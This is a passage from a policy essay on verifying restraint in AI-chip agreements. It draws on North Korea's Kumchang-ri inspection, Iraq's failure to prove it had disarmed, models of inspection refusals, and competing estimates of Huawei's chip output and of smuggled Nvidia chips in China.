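Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, worried that other states would start charging the United States for proof that they were keeping their agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999). A state might create suspicious sites to sell access to them. Suppose a state spends $40 million on a guarded hall with a heavy power connection and puts no chips in it. If an AI coalition pays $100 million to look inside, the state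 makes $60 million. An existence check would not stop this, because the state has declared nothing about the hall. A search for hidden chips would show that the hall is empty, but the coalition pays for the search whatever it finds.

North Korea probably did not dig at Kumchang-ri to obtain a fee. According to NTI, satellites photographed tunnel and pipeline construction there in 1989, long before anyone discussed one.

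Agreeing on free access before any suspicion arises, for instance through challenge inspections, would avoid having to pay for entry, but a state could still refuse inspectors later. The IAEA paid no fee for its September 1992 visit to a site that turned out to have no nuclear role, because North Korea had already offered to open undeclared sites. North Korea withdrew that offer once the inspectors wanted to look below ground. The IAEA also had a formal right to special inspections, but when North Korea refused, the agency had no way to enter without consent. It reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. When the United States sought sanctions in 1994, China and Japan opposed them.

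A right of access is more useful if the state automatically loses something by refusing. The 1994 agreement gave Washington some leverage of this kind in 1999, because North Korea stood to lose its fuel oil and new reactors if the deal collapsed. This may be why North Korea settled for less than the $300 million in cash it had demanded. Threatening to end the deal was an imperfect option, since doing so would also have freed North Korea to restart Yongbyon. Suspending part of the payment until inspectors get in would be easier to carry out than abandoning the whole agreement.

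The terms of access can also limit what a state earns each time it comes under suspicion. North Korea had asked for $300 million for one visit, but the Americans secured the right to return. Rubin argued that this would discourage North Korea from converting the tunnels later. A coalition could agree in advance on how inspectors would protect military secrets at a site, giving the state less reason to demand compensation. The IAEA offered to discuss such arrangements in 1993, without success.

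Even free inspections cannot clear every suspicion. A Republican congressional aide told the Los Angeles Times that North Korea had thousands of caves that might hold a reprocessing plant. According to CBS News (1999), the Pentagon had reportedly named 12 other sites it wanted to visit. If a coalition makes further payments depend on clearing every suspected site, the state can bargain over each one. The coalition can reduce the number of these sites by investigating weak reports before making them public. Once the Kumchang-ri story had reached the newspapers and Congress, the administration could no longer quietly decide that the evidence was too thin.

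### Volpe's balance between threat and promise

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state is best placed to win concessions by threatening to build nuclear weapons when it has neither too little nor too much nuclear capability. If it has too little, nobody believes the threat, and if it has too much, it must make costly sacrifices to convince others that it will keep its promise to stop. He argues that the best position has historically coincided with the ability to make fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a bomb.

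The 1994 deal fits this argument well. North Korea had just unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for four or five weapons and had a plant that could separate it, so the threat was real. The promise was also fairly easy to check, because it covered known buildings that inspectors could watch for activity. The possibility that North Korea had hidden plutonium weakened the promise, but the United States chose to deal with that later. The deal is not independent support for the argument, since North Korea is one of the three cases Volpe used to test it.

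Kumchang-ri fits Volpe's argument less neatly, because the tunnels could not produce anything. His argument concerns a whole country's capability, and Yongbyon still supplied the underlying threat. He describes a trade-off in which a larger real programme makes the threat more convincing but the promise of restraint harder to believe. The tunnels show that a false suspicion can escape this trade-off, since an empty tunnel can seem as dangerous as the other side imagines, yet a few days of inspection can reassure it. The state can use each tunnel this way only once, because the inspection it is paid to allow also ends the suspicion.

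For AI, the same trade-off would favour a state that could plausibly reach the frontier within a few years over one already there. A state with a few hundred chips has little to threaten with, while one that has already trained a frontier model would struggle to prove it had given the model up, because it could keep a secret copy.

### The 2008 declaration and the centrifuges

The American team had been right about Kumchang-ri, but the wider fears of a secret programme also proved correct. Uranium enrichment is a second route to a bomb, and its centrifuges can fit in an ordinary-looking building. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. The consortium stopped its fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and restarted Yongbyon. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

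A new deal in 2007 promised North Korea energy aid in return for disabling Yongbyon and making a complete declaration of all its nuclear programmes. Hecker (2011), an American nuclear scientist, describes a visit in early 2008 that convinced him that North Korea had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other parties met their obligations. That June North Korea submitted a declaration that dealt mainly with plutonium and gave no account of an enrichment plant. The declared plutonium total could not settle the dispute over 1992, because North Korea had since separated the plutonium in the fuel it unloaded in 1994. Later in 2008 the talks stalled over whether inspectors could take samples, the method that had exposed the discrepancies in 1992. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

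In November 2010 North Korea invited Hecker back and showed him a plant it had built at Yongbyon, the site that inspectors and satellites had watched most closely. Its officials said the plant held 2,000 centrifuges, according to Hecker (2010), *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit*. The Deccan Herald reported that he had expected a few small groups of machines and instead found a modern plant with more than a thousand in neat rows. A plant of that size probably needed years of earlier work, some of it before the 2008 declaration. Hecker could not tell from one visit whether North Korea had other centrifuges elsewhere.

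## Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed

North Korea dispelled a false suspicion by letting Americans walk through its empty tunnels. Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons left when the United States led an invasion in March 2003 to remove them, but this was harder to prove. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal in secret in 1991, along with many of the records that could have proved the destruction.

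### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. In April 1990 its president, Saddam Hussein, boasted that Iraq also had binary chemical weapons, which keep two ingredients apart until shortly before use, and threatened to burn half of Israel. That August he invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove his army out in early 1991.

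UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Economic sanctions would continue until the Council was satisfied. The Arms Control Association points out that the burden of proof was on Iraq, which had to declare everything so that inspectors could check it. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest.

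The scientists working for Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, advised him to declare everything, according to *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a talk that draws on the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. He chose to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Within weeks, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment from an undeclared nuclear weapons programme.

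In July 1991 Kamil ordered the destruction of weapons that Iraq had not declared. Iraqi crews blew up or burned munitions and poured chemicals into the ground, with no UN inspector present. Iraq later said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by the inspectors who replaced UNSCOM. The secret destruction instead prolonged the process for years, because nobody could establish how much Iraq had destroyed.

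### The disclosures of 1995

Iraq began to admit the secret destruction in 1992 but went on denying that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of one, and Iraqi leaders argued about what to say. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and get the sanctions lifted. Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons in its accounts of its chemical weapons, so a confession would make the inspectors reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had produced large quantities of biological agents but denied putting any into weapons, which was hard to believe.

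Five weeks later Kamil quarrelled with Saddam's family, fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal. They packed boxes of hidden documents into a henhouse on a farm he owned, tipped off the inspectors and blamed him for the deception. Iraq now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

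*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on recordings of Saddam's meetings, quotes a 2004 CIA review that judged Iraq's release of the documents a genuine attempt to come clean and found that major concealment ended in 1995. But Iraq could not correct a false declaration without also proving that it had lied. The documents described weapons work that UNSCOM had not suspected, and Western governments took them as proof that Iraq hid things well and confessed only when caught.

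UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December.

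### The missing bombs

To estimate what Iraq might still have, inspectors drew up a material balance for each type of weapon:

remaining = made or imported − used − destroyed.

The remainder is calculated from the other figures, so an error in any of them can look like a hidden stock. For example, Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 chemical aircraft bombs in the 1980s, but in 1998 an inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters that put the number at about 13,000. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group that summarised the inspectors' reports, gives the exact difference as 6,526. If the document was right and Iraq had made as many bombs as it said, it could still have had that many.

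A state can understate how many weapons it has left by exaggerating how many it has used. It could hide chips in the same way, by claiming that more had burned out than really had. But the gap between the two Iraqi figures could also have had an innocent cause. The air force document might have been incomplete, or a factory manager might have tried to please his superiors by reporting bombs he had never filled. Inspectors could not go back and count the bombs that had fallen on Iranian troops a decade earlier.

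The weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 left more evidence, but not enough to prove its claim. Traces in the soil can show that someone dumped a chemical there, but not how much. The Project on Defense Alternatives lists about 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX whose destruction inspectors could not verify. Inspectors also thought Iraq might have made 7,000 litres more anthrax than it admitted.

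Iraq's difficulty in proving that it had disarmed is another argument for the MIRI draft's rule that the coalition must certify the destruction of chips. A state that destroyed thousands of chips in private might never be able to prove it.

### The last inspections and the war

Inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They now worked for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. In early March 2003, Iraq promised to propose a way of verifying how much VX and anthrax it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). VX and anthrax were among 30 issues that Blix considered unresolved.

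Iraq also gave Blix the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction of 1991. He said that if Iraq had such detailed lists of people, it surely had records of the quantities too, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. His inference was reasonable, but it meant that by cooperating, Iraq had given him a new reason to think it was holding something back. The inspectors asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and got 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. They had to leave before they could interview some of the people who had destroyed the anthrax.

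The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but had planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American forces later recovered several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s, but found no arsenal like the one the American government had described.

According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023), scholars still disagree about whether the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists or mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If it mainly wanted dominance, even a perfect set of records from 1991 might not have prevented the war.

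### Saddam's enemies

After the war, many people concluded that Saddam had wanted his enemies to believe he might still have the weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, cite the Iraq Survey Group's view that he saw a benefit in keeping Iran, Israel and opponents at home uncertain. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that uses the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, also considers it feasible that he was trying to deter Iran. Iraqi officials believed that chemical weapons had been essential to their survival in the war with Iran, so they had a reason not to look disarmed.

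*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the deterrence explanation in the records of Saddam's meetings, and argues that Iraqi officials kept quiet because they feared American punishment. Braut-Hegghammer notes that UN inspectors had suggested the deterrence explanation as early as 1992, and that some of the people who held it then also worked on the investigation after the war. The investigation's finding therefore does not independently confirm the inspectors' earlier suggestion.

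Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. This suggests that people can keep believing in a hidden capability after it is gone, even if nobody is trying to maintain that belief.

### Saddam's bodyguards

A second explanation is that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) sets out the evidence, much of it assembled by Gregory Koblentz. The United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Organization, which was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

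In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, security offices and similar sites. This pattern is strong evidence for the second explanation, because a government that only wanted to look dangerous would have had no special reason to choose those places.

Protecting Saddam helps to explain why Iraq never gave a convincing account of the secret destruction. The security services had carried out much of it, according to Braut-Hegghammer, and Iraqi leaders did not want to implicate them. But protecting Saddam cannot explain the false declarations of spring 1991, when Kamil was trying to hide whole weapons programmes from the inspectors.

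### The price of each admission

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, gives a third explanation, which is that continued denial would keep the sanctions in place, but each new admission also made the Security Council less likely to lift them. Aziz and Kamil argued about this choice in 1995, and the reaction to the documents from the farm suggests that Kamil was right to worry. In late 2002, Iraqi officials removed previously declared historical information from parts of their new declaration because they feared that someone would use it to justify an invasion.

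She also found that Saddam's officials did not always obey him. When he decided to cooperate fully, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order was genuine. Some employees hid valuable documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Officials who did obey told staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, so that nobody could mistake the words for evidence of a weapon. Foreign governments interpreted such precautions as attempts to clean up incriminating sites.

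*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on her work but objects that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Iraq also had good reason to doubt that the United States would ever reward it for telling the truth. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the inspectors' strategy could work only if Iraq believed that sanctions would end once it had disarmed. He also said that lifting them was politically impossible for American leaders.

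With this addition, the third explanation fits the most evidence, since it accounts for both the early lies and the clumsy disclosures that followed. The need to protect Saddam best explains why Iraq blocked particular visits. Deterrence may have played some part, but the case for it depends heavily on what Saddam said after his capture. In all three explanations, Iraq had no weapons to hide but still obstructed the inspectors trying to confirm this.

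### When inspectors cannot find what a state claimed

Most of Iraq's missing weapons had once existed, so Iraq could at least show inspectors the pits where it had destroyed them. A state that had falsely claimed to have weapons would have no such pits to show and no witnesses to the destruction.

In the earlier example, a state owns 60,000 chips, declares 100,000 and collects $3,000 a year for each. If inspectors arrive after five years and find 60,000, the other 40,000 could be invented or hidden in an undeclared building. Suppose the state confesses that it made them up and offers to return the $600 million it received for them. A state that was hiding 40,000 chips might say the same to end the search, because being caught would cost it $2 billion at the earlier example's fine of $50,000 per chip. The confession therefore does little to show whether the missing chips exist, and the original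 declaration of 100,000 becomes evidence that the state is hiding some.

UNMOVIC was still quoting Saddam's 1990 boast thirteen years later, though as background to Iraq's weapons programmes and not as proof that Iraq was hiding anything. According to Iraqi statements, a project to develop a new bomb for chemical agents began in the same month as the boast. A boast can thus give a state a reason to build some of what it has claimed, which makes it even harder for inspectors to know how much to look for.

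Satellites showed how many missiles Khrushchev had, but chips can be kept in an ordinary-looking building, so a search may never cover enough buildings to rule out 40,000 hidden chips.

A coalition could announce that it would treat every missing chip as a hidden one. A fine of $50,000 per chip should discourage a state from inventing one to earn $3,000 a year. But the rule would also punish careless record-keeping. A state that honestly lost track of 1 per cent of its 60,000 chips would owe $30 million. The rule would also give a state that had already declared phantom chips a new reason to keep inspectors out.

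The coalition could instead let states withdraw false entries before the first inspection if they repay the money. It would have to limit this offer to chips that no inspector had seen and no supplier had recorded selling. Otherwise a state could take real chips off the list and hide them.

### How much a refusal reveals

American leaders took Iraq's resistance to inspection as a sign that it had weapons. An invented example shows how wrong such an inference can be. Suppose that, out of 100 states, 10 hide weapons and refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time. Another 30 have no hidden weapons but are protecting a bluff or some other secret, and refuse 60 per cent of the time. The remaining 60 have little to protect and refuse 5 per cent of the time.

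| Type of state | Number | Chance of refusing | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides weapons | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Protects a bluff or another secret | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Has little to protect | 60 | 5% | 3 |

Nine of the 30 states that refuse have hidden weapons. That is 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the states, so a refusal is real evidence of hidden weapons. But a coalition that punished every refusal would punish 21 states that have none.

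Suppose an analyst overlooks the middle group's reasons for refusing and assumes that those 30 states also refuse only 5 per cent of the time. The analyst would then expect 1.5 refusals from them instead of 18. The total number of expected refusals would fall to 13.5, and the analyst would conclude that a refusal means hidden weapons 67 per cent of the time.

Coe and Vaynman describe a mistake of this kind in Washington. Senior officials read Iraq's refusals as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be resisting to protect the regime.

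Iraq had cheated before, so analysts were right to start with more suspicion than the example assumes. Suppose that among 100 states with a similar record, 50 hide weapons, 30 protect something else and 20 have little to protect. With the same refusal rates, 64 states refuse, and 45 of them (70 per cent) have weapons. An analyst who overlooked the other reasons for refusing would put that share at 95 per cent. A bad record makes a refusal more worrying, but it also makes this error more dangerous, because 95 per cent can look certain enough to justify a war.

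Letting inspectors in is much stronger evidence in the first example. Of the 70 states that do so, only one has hidden weapons.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A coalition could make refusals more informative by giving innocent states fewer reasons to refuse. If inspections no longer threatened the secrets of the 30 states in the middle group, and those states refused only 5 per cent of the time, the 67 per cent figure would be correct. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why such inspections are hard to design.

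In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it does not. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating likely to fail, so that the first state does better by complying. But monitoring can also reveal where that state is weak. If it reveals too much, the other state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the maximum that the inspected state can safely allow.

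Monitoring can fail because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. If they learned only that, some level of monitoring would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. In Iraq, the inspections that would have satisfied Washington would also have helped Saddam's enemies to overthrow him. *Sanctions with Inspectors* adds that asking Iraq for a list of its former weapons facilities was much like asking for a list of targets to bomb. A register of AI data centre locations could worry a government for the same reason.

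Inspections can also reveal a weakness that the state has hidden. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections needed to verify limits on armies and air forces. Its navy department warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help protect France from German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how weak Britain's forces were. Britain depended on others overestimating its strength, though it had not published false figures, so it belongs with the states in the example that refuse inspections to protect a bluff.

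Coe and Vaynman claim that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They note that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. Debs and Monteiro are more doubtful that inspections could have removed the uncertainty. The survey team had the advantage of working after Saddam's government had fallen, when officials no longer had to protect him. Even a complete search for existing weapons would not have shown how many Iraq had destroyed in 1991, though that would have mattered less once inspectors were confident that nothing remained.

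The model also assumes that monitoring can miss real arming but never gives a false alarm. Iraq's missing bombs were a false alarm, produced by comparing one set of old figures with another. The model therefore leaves out the problem facing a state that once exaggerated its programme. Such a state could allow every inspection the model requires and still appear to be hiding the difference between its old claims and its actual programme.

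Better procedures can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected, but thought that the inspections would catch enough.

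Another possibility is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be independent of any single government, but the CIA's use of its teams gave Iraq good reason to doubt that what inspectors saw would stay with the UN. An AI inspectorate would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the United States and China, where much of the expertise is, and a smaller state might well suspect them of reporting to their own governments.

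## Estimates of China's AI chips in the dispute over US export controls

No outsider has a legal right to count the AI chips in China, whereas UN inspectors had a legal right to look for weapons in Iraq. The US government has therefore had to rely on estimates when deciding which chips to let American companies sell in China. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, told the government that its Chinese competitor Huawei might soon be able to supply the whole world.

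The dispute was over whether the United States should loosen the export controls it had imposed on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nobody had offered to pay China for restraint, and the high estimates came from a company that wanted to sell in China, not from Beijing. But as in the proposed restraint agreements, a government's offer could depend on how large it thought another country's programme was. Chinese AI developers also had a reason to hide any restricted Nvidia chips they were using.

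A high estimate of Huawei's output could lead Washington to loosen its export controls or to tighten them. If Huawei can make enough chips whatever the United States does, the controls cost American companies sales and achieve little. But if Huawei is a serious competitor that still depends on foreign parts, officials might tighten the controls. Beijing therefore could not be sure that boasting about Huawei would help it. Nvidia stood to gain only if officials concluded that the controls achieved little.

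### Estimates of Huawei's output

The Wire China reviewed the report that Nvidia gave the government. Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. It warned that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand" because of its stockpile and the growing capacity of SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures its chips. The report's figures came from a think tank, a consultancy, Wall Street firms and press reports, with no new modelling by Nvidia.

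The US Commerce Department had given Congress a much lower figure in June 2025, saying that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In December, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Huawei with Nvidia under two sets of assumptions, one at the top of the published estimates and one twice as high. The research institute Epoch AI published an estimate in September 2026, calculated from the memory available for each type of Huawei chip.

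| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's report | 1 million | No total given |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese companies) | No figure given |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Press reports of Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | 1.5 million |

If Epoch is right about 2025, Nvidia's forecast was 25 per cent too high. Epoch's estimate matches the scenario that McGuire had called very aggressive. It is far above the Commerce Department's forecast, but the department was describing what China could make, and many of the chips in Epoch's total contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch and the department could both be roughly right if Huawei assembled several hundred thousand chips from foreign parts. Epoch's estimate also depends on assumptions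 about stockpiles and smuggling, so it cannot settle the matter.

### Chips, dies and computing power

Nvidia's report did not mention that its chips perform better than Huawei's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Epoch therefore converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia equal 23 million.

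The comparison also depends on whether it includes chips with foreign parts. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in large quantities. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Measure for 2026 | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
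| Number of chips | About 25% |
| Computing power | Under 4% |
| Memory speed, counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 1.4% |
| Computing power, counting only those chips | About 0.5% |

Counting chips can hide a fall in relative computing power. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's output grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, but its computing power relative to Nvidia's falls from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent, because Nvidia improves its chips and makes more of them.

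Rated computing power is also an incomplete measure. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100. According to Epoch, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips and gave up, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. To compensate, Huawei connects many more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in a product planned for late 2026. Epoch thinks this could narrow the gap in practice, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

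Some large figures count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, instead of finished chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies. Nvidia's report cited a Reuters story that Huawei had a stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. McGuire describes nearly 3 million dies, enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000 finished 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Mistaking those dies for chips would greatly overstate what Huawei planned to sell.

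### What each source gained from its figure

Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, so it had much to gain from showing that the controls were futile. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist who supports the restrictions, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers and had damaged its credibility in Congress. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but a spokesperson said China's ability to make competitive AI systems was a fact.

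The low figure suited the Commerce Department because it suggested that its export controls were working. McGuire had helped to design those controls as a government official and wanted to keep them. But even his high estimate gives Huawei only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, so his conclusion does not depend on a low one. Epoch does not sell chips, and it publishes its assumptions so that others can check them. It puts Huawei's 2026 share at no more than 6 per cent, even at the extremes of its margin of error.

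Huawei wants Chinese developers to commit to its chips and has presented a roadmap in which each generation doubles the computing power of the last. But Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full international launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei had also raised the price of one Ascend model by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports. A shortage helps to justify a price rise, but a company trying to win customers has little reason to invent one, so Xu's admission is strong evidence against Nvidia's claim that Huawei could satisfy global demand.

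### Restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands

The firmest evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips through a network linked to China. That would be roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. The pleas are good evidence of this scheme but do not show how many others succeeded.

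US officials have also said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The United States does not allow companies to export Blackwell chips to China. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios cited US intelligence when he said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*. The officials did not publish technical evidence.

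In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, an independent research group, found evidence in Chinese AI models of which chips had been used to train them. When a developer starts to train a model, software fills it with random numbers. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends partly on how many cores it has, and traces of the pattern survive training. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces that match Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Traces in earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's previous generation of chips.

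The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the matches are far too close to be chance. They show which type of chip a developer used to start each model. The developer probably used the same type to train it, but this is an inference. Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

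The location matters because a Chinese company could have rented Blackwell chips in another country. Companies and their lawyers had generally thought this was legal, but the Commerce Department now says its rules have forbidden it since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The traces in DeepSeek's models could therefore come from smuggled chips or from chips rented abroad, a practice whose legality is disputed.

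Nvidia has rejected some of the allegations. When a news report in December 2025 said that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and called it far-fetched. UA.News reports that the US and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer with data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said that those data centres were legitimate and that its staff had visited them. Such visits can confirm that a data centre exists, but they cannot show who is renting the chips or where the chips will be a month later.

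Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. According to UA.News, Epoch AI estimates that about 2 million advanced chips reached China through concealed routes in 2024 and 2025. That would be nearly 30 per cent of Nvidia's output in those years, if the company made about 4.5 million chips in 2025 and half as many in 2024. The figure has passed through two news outlets, so it should be treated with caution. The Straits Times, by contrast, describes the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest.

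### What each kind of evidence can establish

Court cases give a minimum for smuggling, because prosecutors can count only what they have found. Developers' own training reports also give a minimum for the chips they have. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, so it had access to at least that many. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for its later V4-Pro model, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. This is a rougher minimum, since it assumes that DeepSeek used the same type of chip throughout training.

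Factory capacity sets a maximum for output, but actual output can be far lower. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut) a month, while its baseline forecast for Ascend required at most 20,000. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) cites SMIC's total capacity of about 1.12 million smaller wafers a month as a sign of Chinese progress. That figure is even less useful for estimating AI chip output, because it covers every kind of chip SMIC makes.

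Memory supply should give a tighter maximum, because Huawei cannot finish a chip without memory, but that maximum is reliable only if analysts know about every stockpile and substitute. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Epoch's later estimate is about three times as high. Chinese companies had stockpiled roughly 13 million units of foreign memory before American restrictions took effect, and Huawei appears to have received most of them. In 2026 Huawei also began to fit about half of its chips with slower, more plentiful memory.

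Epoch tries to include smuggled memory by looking for unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. It calls the resulting estimate highly speculative. The estimate is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because the distributors' revenue could have risen for other reasons and smugglers could have used other suppliers.

Customs data do not give a minimum or a maximum for China either. UA.News reports an Epoch estimate that about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Some may have served local customers, some may have served Chinese companies over the internet, and others may have gone on to China. Complete records of these imports would set a maximum for the chips that reached China through Malaysia, but not for those that took other routes.

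Satellite photographs can help set an upper limit on the number of chips running at a single site, because a data centre cannot run more chips than its power supply allows. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated that it could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment and had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The photographs cannot show whether the site is full of chips or how many chips China has elsewhere.

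When engineers took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, they found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies. This was evidence of hidden imports, and it also showed that Huawei's sales were a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make. However, a teardown cannot show how many chips of the same kind exist.

Hidden imports can make China's own chip industry look stronger than it is. About a third of the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, yet all of them count towards Huawei's output. The Nvidia spokesperson cited Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware as proof of what China's industry could do. According to The Straits Times, leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on American chips and use domestic ones more for running them. If a developer hides its use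 of Nvidia chips in training, outsiders may credit Huawei's chips for the resulting model. Hiding chips therefore makes the exaggeration more believable in this case, whereas in the payment model a state could use phantom chips to keep real ones hidden.

### From looser controls to tighter ones

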